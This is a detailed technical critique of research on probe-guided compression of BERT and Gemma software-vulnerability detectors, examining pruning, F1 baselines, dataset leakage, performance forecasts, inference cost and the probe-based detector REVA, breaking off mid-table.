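Based on the probe results, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues removed 8 of BERT's 24 layers (33.3%) and 13 of Gemma's 18 (72.2%). They report no loss of precision. They also quantised the detectors, which had little effect at 8 bits. Comparing the 8-bit models with and without their upper layers isolates the effect of pruning on accuracy at that bit width. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the task of naming the type of flaw.

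| Detector | Layers kept | DiverseVul | PrimeVul | Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 of 24 | −0.27 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| Gemma | 5 of 18 | −0.30 | −0.83 | +2.10 |

Five of the six changes are under one percentage point. In a test set of 7,000 functions, about the size of the paper's one breakdown by flaw type, an accuracy near 77% has a margin of error of about one point, so the small losses may be partly due to chance. The paper's most striking result is that removing nearly three quarters of Gemma's layers reduced its accuracy so little.

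The 2.1-point gain on Big-Vul may not come from pruning, because the researchers fine-tuned the two versions of Gemma differently. They fine-tuned each version by learning a correction to its weight matrices, built from two thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. A higher rank allows a richer correction. They used rank 256 for unpruned Gemma but tried both 256 and 1,024 for pruned Gemma. If every layer gets the same kind of correction, the pruned model's five layers at rank 1,024 have about 11% more trainable numbers than the unpruned model's 18 layers at rank 256. The gain could therefore come from the higher rank, or from having two attempts instead of one. Fine-tuning unpruned Gemma at rank 1,024 as well would show whether pruning helped.

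### Did the probes choose the best layer?

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues compared their cut with removing layers at random and with halving the cut-off, and both alternatives gave worse detectors. These comparisons show that the choice of layers matters, but neither isolates the contribution of the probes.

Random removal usually takes out layers from the middle of the stack. The remaining layers then receive activations unlike those they were trained on, and fine-tuning has to compensate for every gap. Cutting from the top leaves no gaps, so any method that keeps the lower layers together could have the same advantage over random removal, even if it picks the cut-off at random. There are also 735,471 ways to remove 8 of 24 layers, so a few random draws reveal little about how good the best choice could be.

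Halving the cut-off would leave BERT with 8 layers instead of 16, and Gemma with two or three instead of five. A detector with half as many layers might well do worse wherever the original cut had been. The result suggests that the cut-offs chosen with the probes did not keep far more layers than necessary, but it can't show whether layer 16 is a better place to cut BERT than layer 13 or 19.

Other work on pruning suggests that there are many good choices of which layers to remove. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that often removed different layers than two methods based on the similarity between layers, yet the pruned models performed about equally well. When several choices work, a good result from one of them is weak evidence for the reasoning behind that choice.

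Choosing layers with probes kept two thirds of BERT's layers but little more than a quarter of Gemma's, and both detectors worked, which counts in the probes' favour. A fixed rule such as "keep two thirds" would have left Gemma with 12 layers, more than twice as many as it needed. The probes may have found a real difference between the models, although nobody has shown that BERT would have performed worse after a cut as deep as Gemma's.

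A fairer test would fine-tune BERT with 8, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 24 layers, and Gemma with 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 18, using the same rank for every run. If accuracy rose until the cut-off chosen with the probes and then levelled off, the probes would have correctly indicated the shortest adequate model. If it levelled off much earlier or later, they would have added little to the rule of cutting somewhere in the middle. This would take 13 fine-tuning runs per dataset, ideally repeated with different random seeds because the differences are so small.

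### An F1 that flagging everything could reach

On the simpler task of deciding whether a function is vulnerable at all, the detectors have F1 scores between 95.3% and 99.5%. With ten vulnerable samples for every safe one, however, flagging everything gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 10/11, so

F1 = 2 × (10/11) × 1 / (10/11 + 1) = 20/21 ≈ 95.2%

The lowest reported score is only 0.1 points higher.

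Unpruned Gemma scored an F1 of 95.9% on DiverseVul but flagged 455 of 1,000 safe functions as vulnerable. These figures imply that it caught about 96% of the roughly 10,000 vulnerable samples. Flagging every function as vulnerable would give an F1 only 0.7 points lower.

In the next table, each detector's recall and false positive rate stay fixed, and only the mix of vulnerable and safe functions changes. The third detector is the best one Chen and colleagues trained when they introduced DiverseVul. It found 43.3% of vulnerable functions and flagged 3.5% of safe ones.

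| Detector | Ten vulnerable to one safe | Equal numbers | PrimeVul's test portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 95.2% | 66.7% | 5.2% |
| Unpruned Gemma | 95.9% | 79.7% | 10.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' best | 60.3% | 59.0% | 32.0% |

The two trained detectors were tested on different data, so the table doesn't show which is better. It does show how much the results depend on the ratio of safe to vulnerable functions. The most selective detector looks far worse than flagging everything in the first column, but six times better in the last, which has about 36 safe functions for each vulnerable one.

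This also affects the comparison between pruned and unpruned models. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report that compressed Gemma gained up to 1.6 points of F1 over the original. A 1.6-point gain is a third of the 4.8-point range between flagging everything and a perfect score. But F1 alone doesn't show whether the gain came from fewer false alarms or from flagging more code, which raises F1 on this dataset. Comparing false positive rates before and after pruning would show which.

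Flagging every function can't produce the F1 of 99.5% at the top of the reported range. At this ratio, that score allows at most about 100 false alarms per 1,000 safe functions, even if the detector misses no vulnerable ones. A detector this accurate has learned something that separates vulnerable from safe functions almost perfectly, which is surprising given how poorly other detectors do on functions from the same sources.

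### More samples than vulnerable functions

The size of the training data offers a clue to what the detectors learned. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used about 480,000 C and C++ samples to cover 12 types of flaw, far more than the number of vulnerable functions in their three sources. The figures for Big-Vul below come from *StagedVulBERT* (2024), which trains a detector on that dataset.

| Dataset | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
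|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 330,492 |
| PrimeVul | 6,968 | 228,800 |
| Big-Vul | 10,900 | 177,736 |
| Total | 36,813 | 737,028 |

Even the total of 36,813 overstates the number of usable vulnerable functions, because PrimeVul draws on the other two datasets and all three cover many more than 12 flaw types. If half of the 480,000 samples were safe, the remaining 240,000 would still be more than six times that total. The evaluation on DiverseVul has the same problem, since its 1,000 safe functions imply about 10,000 vulnerable ones. That is over half of all the vulnerable functions in DiverseVul, before setting any aside for training.

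Only the non-vulnerable functions are numerous enough to fill the gap, and the way these datasets store flaw types makes it easy to include them by mistake. For DiverseVul, Chen and colleagues looked up the CWE for each security issue and the commit that fixed it, and they included the unchanged functions in the same files as non-vulnerable. DiverseVul has an average of 44 non-vulnerable functions per commit. Ding and colleagues also count a commit's unchanged functions as benign in PrimeVul, which has about 34 benign functions per commit. Someone who collected every function with a given CWE without checking the vulnerable label would therefore get mostly non-vulnerable code.

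This is an inference from the counts. The researchers could instead have copied vulnerable functions many times to enlarge the rarer types. That would create a different problem if they did it before splitting the data into training and test sets, because the detector would be tested on functions that were also in its training data.

If the labels do come from commits, a detector that names the right CWE may only be recognising the kind of file a function comes from. For instance, image-processing code tends to have memory errors, and a function's names and library calls show that it processes images even if it has no flaw. A few projects supply much of the data. The Linux kernel accounts for 1,458 of DiverseVul's 7,514 commits, and ImageMagick, an image-processing program, accounts for 330. A random split would put functions from the same commit in both the training and test sets, so a detector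 could learn which CWE goes with which file.

Detectors do seem to learn this sort of thing. When Chen and colleagues tested on projects absent from training, F1 fell from 49% to 9.4%. They suspect that models overfit to the coding habits of particular projects. They also checked 50 of their vulnerable labels by hand and found only 60% correct. In *Guessing as a service*, Panebianco, Longari and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded that overfitting undermined the apparently strong results of PDBERT, a fine-tuned detector with a precision of 0.91.

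The task may therefore have been easy enough for the five layers left in Gemma after pruning. The names in a function are available from the first layer, and recognising the source of a file may need little more. Judging whether a loop can write past the end of a buffer requires the model to relate a bound, an index and the size of a piece of memory, possibly far apart in the code. A model could lose 13 layers without getting worse at recognising the source of a file and still lose much of its ability to detect such overflows. Repeating the comparison on fix pairs from unseen projects would test this, because the two versions of a function come from the same file and use nearly the same names.

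### What should the probe predict?

The choice of property to probe matters because compression doesn't affect all properties equally. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), researchers pruned individual weights from language models and tracked what probes could still recover. Probes for parts of speech lost accuracy much more slowly than probes for how words group into phrases. Removing weights isn't the same as removing layers, but the result suggests that an easy property is a poor guide to how much of a model to keep. Cyclomatic complexity may be easy in this sense, since much of it can be computed by counting keywords such as `if` and `for`.

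An alternative is to train the probes on vulnerability itself. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) does this for safety classification in general. Its classifiers predict the target label directly from the activations of intermediate layers, and they outperformed the original model with all its layers. The pruned model needed no fine-tuning. The paper also cites earlier work in which models that lost 30 to 50% of their layers produced only slightly worse text embeddings.

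Vulnerability probes also tend to work on activations from well before the last layer. The five that Wiryadi selected by cross-validation used activations from 11% to 53% of the way through the layers, so removing all the later layers, nearly half of each model or more, would not have changed the probe's score. Melo and colleagues' pair-ranking curve for C code is so flat from layer 3 to layer 23 that it has no meaningful peak. The sensible choice would be the earliest layer in that flat stretch, but if their direction mostly tracks added code, this would show only where the model represents added code.

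A single cut-off layer may not suit every type of flaw. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) describes probes for five flaw types, with validation accuracies of 71 to 87%. Accuracy peaked at layers 9 to 11 for path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection and unsafe deserialization, but at the final layer for improper certificate validation (CWE-295). Cutting a detector after layer 11 would therefore remove the best layer only for CWE-295.

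The loss might still be small. The researchers also trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that compute attention within a layer. For CWE-295, 960 heads reached an accuracy of at least 65%. Llama 3.1 8B, the model for which the paper reports its steering results, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, so 960 heads must span at least 30 layers. Much of the information is therefore available early, even though the best probe comes last. For path traversal, no single head reached 65%, although probes on whole layers did well. An engineer choosing a cut-off needs the full accuracy curve for each flaw type, because the position of the peak doesn't show how much accuracy an earlier cut would lose.

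The best layers to remove can also depend on what happens to the model afterwards, which complicates the choice when the model will be fine-tuned. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested every possible choice of layer groups in models from four families, about 53,000 pruned models, with and without a simple repair that replaces the missing layers with a linear map. Removing layers from separate places worked best without the repair, but removing one continuous block worked best with it. Methods that ignored the repair when choosing layers missed the best repaired result by up to 189%.

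Su and colleagues then chose which layers to remove one step at a time while applying the repair. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 20 to 66% on five models compared with ReplaceMe, an existing pruning method. Choosing layers for a particular task instead raised accuracy by up to 25 points with the same data. They also derived a score that identifies the block to remove from a single forward and backward pass through the original model, so it competes with probes on compute as well.

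None of these experiments involved vulnerability detection, and fine-tuning can repair a model much more effectively than a linear map can. It can train the remaining layers to do some of what the deleted ones did, so the results of a probe trained before fine-tuning may suggest keeping layers that the detector could do without. This problem doesn't arise if the probe itself is the detector, because the accuracy curve then shows how much accuracy each cut loses.

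## Can probes predict how well a compressed detector will work before it is fine-tuned?

After choosing where to cut a model, an engineer still faces hours of fine-tuning before learning whether the shortened detector is any good. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues use the LPASS probes a second time to forecast the result. For a dataset D,

predicted score(D) = a(D) + β

where a(D) is the accuracy of the complexity probes on D, and the score can be precision, recall or F1. β comes from other datasets D′, on which someone has already fine-tuned and tested the detector:

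β = average of [score(D′) − a(D′)]

The probe sorts functions into five levels of cyclomatic complexity or six of Halstead difficulty, while the detector chooses among ten flaw types and "no flaw". With fewer complexity levels, the probe's accuracy would rise and β would shrink to match. The size of β therefore means little, and the forecast depends only on the gap being about the same on the new dataset.

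The forecast can be checked for the original, uncompressed Gemma with the cyclomatic complexity probe, treating PrimeVul as the new dataset. The paper doesn't report probe accuracies, but they can be worked out from β, the average gap between F1 and probe accuracy on a pair of datasets. For F1, β is 27 points for DiverseVul and PrimeVul, 24 for PrimeVul and Big-Vul, and 18 for DiverseVul and Big-Vul, so the gaps must be 21 points on DiverseVul, 33 on PrimeVul and 15 on Big-Vul. Gemma's F1 on PrimeVul was 89, so the probe's accuracy there was about 89 − 33 = 56%, give or take 1.5 points for rounding. Adding the β of 18 from the other two datasets gives a forecast F1 of 74, which is 15 points too low.

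### The forecast against a guess without a probe

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues left out each dataset in turn and forecast the detector's score on it from the other two. The simplest alternative is to ignore the probe and predict the mean F1 of the same kind of detector on the other two datasets. For Gemma on PrimeVul, this method's prediction is 77.1 (the mean of 74.9 and 79.3), which is 11.9 points too low.

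The table gives the average F1 error in points. The LPASS columns show the published errors, and the "no probe" columns are calculated from the paper's F1 scores. For Gemma with layers removed and no quantisation, they use the version fine-tuned at rank 1,024.

| Compression | BERT, cyclomatic | BERT, Halstead | BERT, no probe | Gemma, cyclomatic | Gemma, Halstead | Gemma, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
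| None | 4 | 6 | 4.3 | 12 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 8 bits | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 13 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 4 bits | 4 | 7 | 4.5 | 11 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Layers removed | 5 | 7 | 4.7 | 12 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Layers removed, 8 bits | 5 | 7 | 4.6 | 12 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Layers removed, 4 bits | 5 | 8 | 4.2 | 13 | 10 | 6.5 |

For BERT with cyclomatic complexity, LPASS and the guess do about equally well. In the other 18 comparisons, the guess has the smaller error.

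The comparison is only approximate because the published errors cover just the flaw types that all three datasets share. If the researchers averaged the errors over those types, misses in opposite directions would not cancel, and LPASS would look worse than it is. For the uncompressed detectors, the gaps calculated from β allow a fairer comparison on overall F1. For BERT, LPASS is off by 1.3 points with cyclomatic complexity and 4.7 with Halstead difficulty, while the guess is off by 4.3. For Gemma, LPASS is off by 10.0 and 11.3 points, and the guess by 7.9. LPASS is therefore clearly better than the guess in one of the four cases, about equal in another, and worse in both Gemma cases. Rounding in the published β values is too small to change this.

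An engineer can't use forecasts that miss by 4 to 13 points to choose which compressed version to fine-tune, because compression changed F1 by less than four points in every case except unpruned Gemma at 4 bits. The paper describes these errors as acceptable, but that depends on what the forecast is used for.

### What the probe contributes

Rearranging the formula separates the probe's contribution from the rest:

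predicted score(D) = average score(D′) + [a(D) − average a(D′)]

The first term is the forecast without a probe. The bracketed term corrects it upward when the probe does better on the new dataset than on the others, and downward when it does worse. For Gemma on PrimeVul, the probe did about 3 points worse than its average on the other two datasets, so the correction lowered a forecast that was already 12 points too low.

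The uncompressed detectors provide twelve such corrections, one for each combination of two models, two complexity measures and three datasets. Six were in the right direction, including all three for BERT with cyclomatic complexity. None were for Gemma with Halstead difficulty, although one of its three corrections was too close to zero for its direction to be certain.

LPASS counts each point of probe accuracy as exactly one point of F1, so a probe can make the forecast worse even when its accuracy is related to the final score. If probe accuracy and F1 vary equally between datasets, the correction reduces the typical error only when their correlation is above 0.5. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues suggest trying non-linear relationships, but even fitting the slope of a straight line would need more than three datasets.

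### Why a stable β proves little

β is reasonably stable across datasets, which Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues take as support for the method, but it would also be fairly stable if the probe were useless. The table compares the real β values for F1 with those of a dummy probe whose accuracy is set to 50% on every dataset, regardless of the model.

| Probe | DiverseVul and PrimeVul | PrimeVul and Big-Vul | DiverseVul and Big-Vul |
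|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cyclomatic | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| BERT, Halstead | 41 | 40 | 37 |
| BERT, always 50% | 33 | 36 | 32 |
| Gemma, cyclomatic | 27 | 24 | 18 |
| Gemma, Halstead | 34 | 35 | 26 |
| Gemma, always 50% | 32 | 34 | 27 |

For Gemma, β varies by 7 points with the fake probe and by 9 with either real one. β is stable mostly because the detectors' scores don't differ much between datasets. Only BERT's probe for cyclomatic complexity gives a noticeably steadier β than the fake one, and with three datasets, that could be luck. A correlation over three points has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. PrimeVul also overlaps with the other two datasets, so the left-out dataset is never entirely new.

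The forecasts for compressed models need similar caution, because LPASS measures β again for each kind of compression. For Gemma with cyclomatic complexity, β averages 23 points over the three datasets before compression and 4 points after 4-bit quantisation. This 19-point drop equals the average F1 that the detectors lost. With Halstead difficulty, β falls slightly further, from 32 to 10. The forecast therefore accounts for the lost F1 only because someone had already fine-tuned, quantised and tested the detectors on other datasets. These results provide no evidence that the probes would have predicted the loss.

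### The cost of a forecast

Training a probe took an average of 0.05 seconds per layer for BERT and 1.49 seconds for Gemma. Including the time to run the model on the code, a full round of probing took 22 to 98 seconds for BERT and 47 to 143 seconds for Gemma, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning took an average of 6,072 seconds for BERT and 5,162 seconds for Gemma, so probing took 1 to 2% as long. Probing may save more time on unpruned models. Fine-tuning each of those took between 2 hours 38 minutes and 3 hours 31 minutes, which suggests that the averages include the pruned versions.

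These figures do not include the fine-tuning needed to obtain β. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues provide values for BERT and Gemma, but not for newer models. An engineer who followed the tested procedure would have to fine-tune a newer model on two other datasets to get its β. This saves work only if there are several more datasets to forecast, and the two runs are already enough to make the guess that uses no probe.

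### Forecasts from many models

Transferability estimation is the wider problem of predicting how well a pre-trained model will do on a task after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning it. Most methods run each candidate model once over labelled examples and score how well its activations separate the labels. *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (2021) proposes such a score for choosing layers as well as models, so it addresses the same two problems as LPASS.

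Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, came closer to the kind of test that LPASS lacks. They used 25 language models, 20 of them damaged by further training on scrambled text, a rough analogue of compression. They probed 12 layers for seven grammatical and semantic properties, such as tense, and used linear regression on the probe accuracies to predict the models' fine-tuned scores on six language tasks. Their baseline replaced the probe accuracies with random numbers.

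Probe results for one property from all 12 layers reduced the prediction error by an average of 38 to 43% over the six tasks, compared with a regression on 12 random numbers. That baseline is weak because a regression with 12 random inputs, fitted to 20 models at a time, overfits badly. By a rough calculation, its error is about 1.7 times that of predicting the models' average score, so predicting the average would also have reduced the error by about 40%.

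Using only three probe accuracies, Zhu and colleagues reduced the error by 42 to 81%. A baseline with three random numbers overfits much less, so overfitting is a less likely explanation for this result. But for each task they chose the best of all 95,284 possible sets of three, and they did no such search for the random baseline. Testing the chosen sets on new models would show how much of the improvement was luck.

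A fixed ranking of models that ignores the data can also beat more elaborate methods. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) examined a standard benchmark of 11 image models. They ranked the models in the same order for every dataset, mostly from large to small. This ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.57 for the best transferability score. The 0.91 is somewhat inflated, since the order seems to have been chosen with knowledge of the results. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions of the same designs, the transferability scores' correlations fell below 0.6 on most datasets. Compressed versions of one model are at least as closely related as the models that remained, so ranking them may be even harder.

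The choice of test can determine which method performs best. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) cites a study of 715,000 experimental variations in which small differences in the models, datasets or measure of success changed which score looked best.

### Choosing among code models

The closest work on code is *How to Select Pre-Trained Code Models for Reuse* (2025). Bi, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned 100 code models, with 42.5 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested whether methods that take little compute could have picked out the best ones. One task was vulnerability detection on Devign, a set of 27,318 C functions from two projects, with hand-checked labels. Unlike LPASS, their linear probe predicts the vulnerability label itself, and it needed only 1,000 functions.

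They scored each method by the best model on its shortlist, from 0 if that model was the worst of the 100 to 1 if it was the best. With a shortlist of one, the linear probe scored 0.32, slightly below the 0.38 for picking the largest model. With a shortlist of five, it scored 0.92, against 0.44 for picking the five largest, and its top ten included the best model. The linear probe was therefore good for narrowing down a long list of models but poor for picking a single one.

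The most quoted time saving, 100 seconds instead of about 2,700 hours, covers only ranking the models. The engineer still has to fine-tune the shortlisted ones, which would take about 270 hours for ten models at an average of 27 hours each. Finding the most suitable model also brings only a modest improvement in performance, which Bi and colleagues estimate at up to 5%.

This is better evidence than the LPASS results that probes can forecast performance, but it concerns uncompressed models that differ widely in design and training. An engineer could rank compressed versions of a model in the same way, but their accuracies would usually differ much less. A linear probe that can't reliably pick the best of 100 varied models may not predict whether an 8-bit version or a pruned one will perform better after fine-tuning.

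### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can weaken the link between a model's original activations and its final accuracy. In *Evidence > Intuition* (2022), a score computed from the activations of seven language models correlated at about 0.95 with how well a classifier sorted news articles using those activations unchanged. The score's correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning was only 0.24 to 0.34. All seven fine-tuned models reached 91 to 94% accuracy, which left little difference to predict.

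In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) replaced some of BERT's layers with random weights and then fine-tuned the whole model. Layers with high probe accuracy were neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. How much a layer's original weights helped also depended on the amount of training data, which probe accuracy on the original model doesn't reflect.

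*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022) found that code models lost the most probed information when fine-tuned for classification tasks, and suggests that such models may rely on spurious features instead of the code's structure. If a vulnerability detector does this, a probe for cyclomatic complexity measures something the fine-tuned detector may no longer use.

### A test for compressed detectors

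A convincing test would record the probe accuracies first, then fine-tune several models on several datasets, each with a range of cut-off layers and bit widths. It should hold out whole models as well as whole datasets, because LPASS was tested only on new datasets, and an engineer usually has one dataset and wants to choose between models or compressed versions. The test should include a probe trained on vulnerability labels alongside the complexity probes, and compare every forecast with the average score of comparable detectors.

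If the true correlation between probe accuracy and final score were 0.5, it would take about 29 independent detectors to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.7 would take about 14. Versions of one model are not independent, so the real numbers would be higher. A detectable correlation may also be too weak to be useful. Under ideal conditions, using a probe with correlation r multiplies the error of a guess made without it by √(1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error by only 13% and one of 0.8 by 40%.

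## Could a probe on a compressed model serve as a cheap monitor?

An engineer can use a probe to check newly written code in two ways. One is to run a separate open model once on each finished function and score the model's activations. This works for code from any source, including a closed model behind an API, but it requires an extra model pass for every function. The other way is to put the probe on the model that writes the code. That model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation, but only whoever runs the model can access them.

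If the probe runs on a separate model that only reads code, an engineer can delete every layer above the probe. For the five models in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, that means nearly half the layers or more. A model that writes code needs all its layers, and quantising it also changes the code it writes. If a team already runs its writing model at 4 bits, a probe on it has to work with the 4-bit model's activations.

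### Where the computation goes

Qwen2.5 7B shows how small a probe is next to the model it reads. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the model's dimensions: 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers, which works out at about 233 million weights per layer. *FuTransformer* (2026), which describes software for running language models on NVIDIA's H100 chip, estimates the operations a layer needs to read S tokens as

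2SP + 2S²HD

Here P is the number of weights in the layer, H is the number of attention heads, and D is the size of the vector each head works with. For a 200-token function, the first term is 93 billion operations and the attention term is 0.3 billion. All 28 layers need about 2.6 trillion operations.

A mean-pooled linear probe needs about 717,000 additions to average the 200 activations, then 3,584 multiplications and as many additions for the weighted sum. The total is about 724,000 operations, or one for every 3.6 million that the model performs. Shrinking the probe would therefore make no noticeable difference, and any worthwhile saving has to come from the forward pass. Stopping the model after layer 14, for example, would save 1.3 trillion operations.

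### What compression saved in LPASS

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues measured how much time and memory their fine-tuned detectors used. The original Gemma took 13 to 18 milliseconds per function and BERT took 5.6. In the table, a time of 2 means the model took twice as long as the original, and the memory columns give the reduction in GPU memory. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Version | Gemma, time | Gemma, memory saved | BERT, time | BERT, memory saved |
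|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper layers removed | 0.22–0.24 | 48–49% | 0.68 | 15% |
| 8 bits | 8.6–22.3 | 33–36% | 9.3–9.5 | 14–18% |
| 4 bits | 4.0–5.2 | 41–44% | 2.7–2.8 | 4–12% |
| 8 bits, upper layers removed | 1.0–3.2 | 49–51% | 6.1–6.3 | 29–32% |
| 4 bits, upper layers removed | 0.8–2.5 | 55–57% | 1.8–1.9 | 19–24% |

Pruning cut inference time by 32% for BERT and by 76 to 78% for Gemma. Quantisation saved memory but made both models several times slower. In the worst case, 8-bit Gemma took about 290 milliseconds per function on PrimeVul, compared with 13 for the original model. It took about 123 milliseconds on Big-Vul, where the original also took 13, so these timings seem to depend on more than the model.

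Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues suspect that the 8-bit and 4-bit layers add operations, which would noticeably slow models this small because they do little other computation. The fastest version of Gemma was the pruned one at its original bit width, at 3 to 4 milliseconds. Quantising it to 4 bits saved only another 6 to 9 percentage points of GPU memory and made it several times slower. On disk, however, the pruned 4-bit files were 73% smaller than the original for Gemma and 87% smaller for BERT.

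The paper's abstract understates what pruning achieved. It gives savings of 42.98% in model size and 23.8% in inference time for Gemma, but the results table gives 57.02% and 76.15%. The two size figures add up to 100% and the two time figures nearly do, which suggests that the abstract reports what was left instead of what was saved. The model's dimensions support the table's size figure, since each of Gemma's layers holds about 110 million of its 2.5 billion parameters, so 13 layers account for 57% of the model. Nearly half of the remaining parameters are in the embedding table, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary and is not pruned.

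### Do newer programs remove the slowdown?

For writing text, mostly yes. A model writes one token at a time and has to fetch all its weights from memory for each one, so moving the weights can take longer than the arithmetic. Qwen2.5 7B has 15.2 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits. An L4, one of NVIDIA's cheaper data-centre GPUs, moves at most 300 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 51 milliseconds. Weights of 4 bits should cut that to about 13. Chen measured how close three ways of running a 4-bit model came:

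| Weights and software | Time per token | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 62.3 ms | 1.00 |
| 4 bits, NF4 with bitsandbytes | 59.4 ms | 1.05 |
| 4 bits, AWQ with Marlin | 45.2 ms | 1.38 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ with ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 ms | 3.59 |

None of the three is slower than the 16-bit model, but the gain from using 4 bits can be 5% or 3.6-fold, depending on the software. Faster GPUs gain less. An H100 used only 27% of its memory bandwidth on the same 16-bit model, partly because launching thousands of small operations takes time that smaller weights do not reduce.

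*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public timings for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. With one request at a time, 4-bit weights made the models 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast, and 8-bit weights made Qwen2.5 14B 1.52 times as fast. With 256 requests at once, the speedup for a 4-bit Gemma 3 12B fell to 1.02 times. The speedup shrinks because one fetch of the weights serves all 256 requests, so arithmetic limits the speed, and these 4-bit methods still convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying.

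A monitor that reads finished code is much like that busy server. It processes all the tokens of a function together, so it uses each fetch of the weights for several hundred tokens. By this reasoning, 4-bit weights would let the monitor fit on a smaller GPU but would hardly make it faster. The available timings don't test this directly because they all include generating text, but they give some indirect support. On an A100, the speedup from 4-bit weights fell from 2.12 to 1.64 when the prompt grew to 30,720 tokens.

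Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits with FP8 should speed up reading, because recent GPUs multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. On an H20 GPU with a 30,720-token prompt, FP8 gave Qwen3 14B a speed-up of 1.68, compared with 1.42 for 4-bit weights. FuTransformer uses FP8 to read prompts and 4-bit weights to write. But in the search experiments described earlier, rounding activations to 8 bits did about as much damage as rounding weights to 4 bits. FP8 therefore saves the most reading time but may disturb a probe more than its bit width suggests. Removing the layers above the probe also saves time, without this risk.

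### REVA, a detector that takes about one second

REVA, the detector that Lbath and Amini built around an attention probe, is the most complete test of a separate reader. It runs on open models without retraining them, but it needs their activations, so it cannot use a model behind an API.

REVA starts by assembling a prompt for the function it will screen. Before any screening, language-model agents read the whole project once and write a threat model, which describes the inputs an attacker controls and where trusted code meets untrusted data. The threat model also lists the dangerous operations and usual checks for the module containing the function. The prompt combines this with the function itself, warnings from the code scanner Semgrep, the places that call the function, the signatures of the helpers it calls, and related types and functions from the same file. The median prompt has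 3,840 tokens, of which 601 are the function's own code. This context was available for 84% of the training functions, and the rest had only the code and Semgrep's warnings.

REVA runs the prompt through the model once, without generating any text. It takes activations from four evenly spaced layers, between 38% and 85% of the way through the model, and skips the layers after the last of these. It keeps only the activations of the function's own tokens, reduces each to 1,024 numbers and joins the four layers. An attention probe with eight heads then turns them into one risk score. The probe has 0.57 million parameters, about one for every 50,000 in the 30-billion-parameter model Muse-Glimmer. It is trained both to classify single functions and to score each vulnerable function above its fixed version. When screening, it scores one function at a time.

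Probes on three different models reached 58.9 to 60.0% accuracy on PrimeVul's test pairs, taking 0.88 to 1.33 seconds per function. Combining the scores from two models raised accuracy only to 60.7%. Replacing the probe's learned weighting with a plain average would lower accuracy by 4.2 points and save almost no computation.

Lbath and Amini compared REVA with two agentic detectors, which call a language model several times per function and let it reason in text. VulTriage looks up descriptions of flaw types and puts the function's control and data flow into words. VulAgent uses specialised agents to propose possible flaws and check them against the project's code. All three rows below show results with GLM-5.3-Flash. Recall is calculated from the published accuracies and false positive rates, using the fact that half the test functions are vulnerable.

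| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Median time | Cost per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVA | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1.33 s | $1.3 |
| VulTriage | 59.2% | 64.4% | 46.0% | 362 s | $13.3 |
| VulAgent | 52.8% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 3,495 s | $97.8 |

REVA and VulTriage are effectively tied here, because the 0.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −2.1 to +3.8. With the other two models, REVA was 5.1 to 6.7 points more accurate than either agentic detector. Some of the agents' errors occurred when they ran out of tokens and gave no verdict, because Lbath and Amini counted those functions as "safe". Lbath and Amini could not reproduce VulTriage's higher published result of 63.6% with GPT-4o.

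The speed gap between REVA and the agentic detectors is so large that measurement details hardly matter, but the cost gap is less certain. REVA's $0.9 to $1.3 per 1,000 functions is its running time multiplied by $3.50 per hour for a rented H200 GPU. This excludes the cost of the threat model that agents write for each project. The agentic detectors' costs are based on public API prices, and a company that ran those models on its own GPUs might pay more or less.

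Chen's best result for Qwen2.5 7B on an H100 is 11.8 milliseconds per token, so the model takes about seven seconds to generate a 601-token function. At one second per function, a single GPU running REVA could screen the output of about seven models generating at that speed.

With Muse-Glimmer, collecting the context took 0.46 of the 0.93 seconds, so a compressed model that ran twice as fast would shorten the whole process by at most a quarter. Leaving out the context, which did not improve accuracy significantly, would save more time. It would remove most of the 0.46 seconds and reduce the model's input from 3,840 tokens to about 600. REVA's only comparison of number formats used the same weight values in both, so the effect of quantisation on its accuracy remains unknown.

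### What a 40% false positive rate means

Half of the functions in REVA's test are vulnerable, but in ordinary development the share is far smaller. Suppose a team screens 1,000 new functions and 1% of them are vulnerable. With REVA's 60% recall and 40% false positive rate:

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 6 | 396 | 402 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 594 | 598 |

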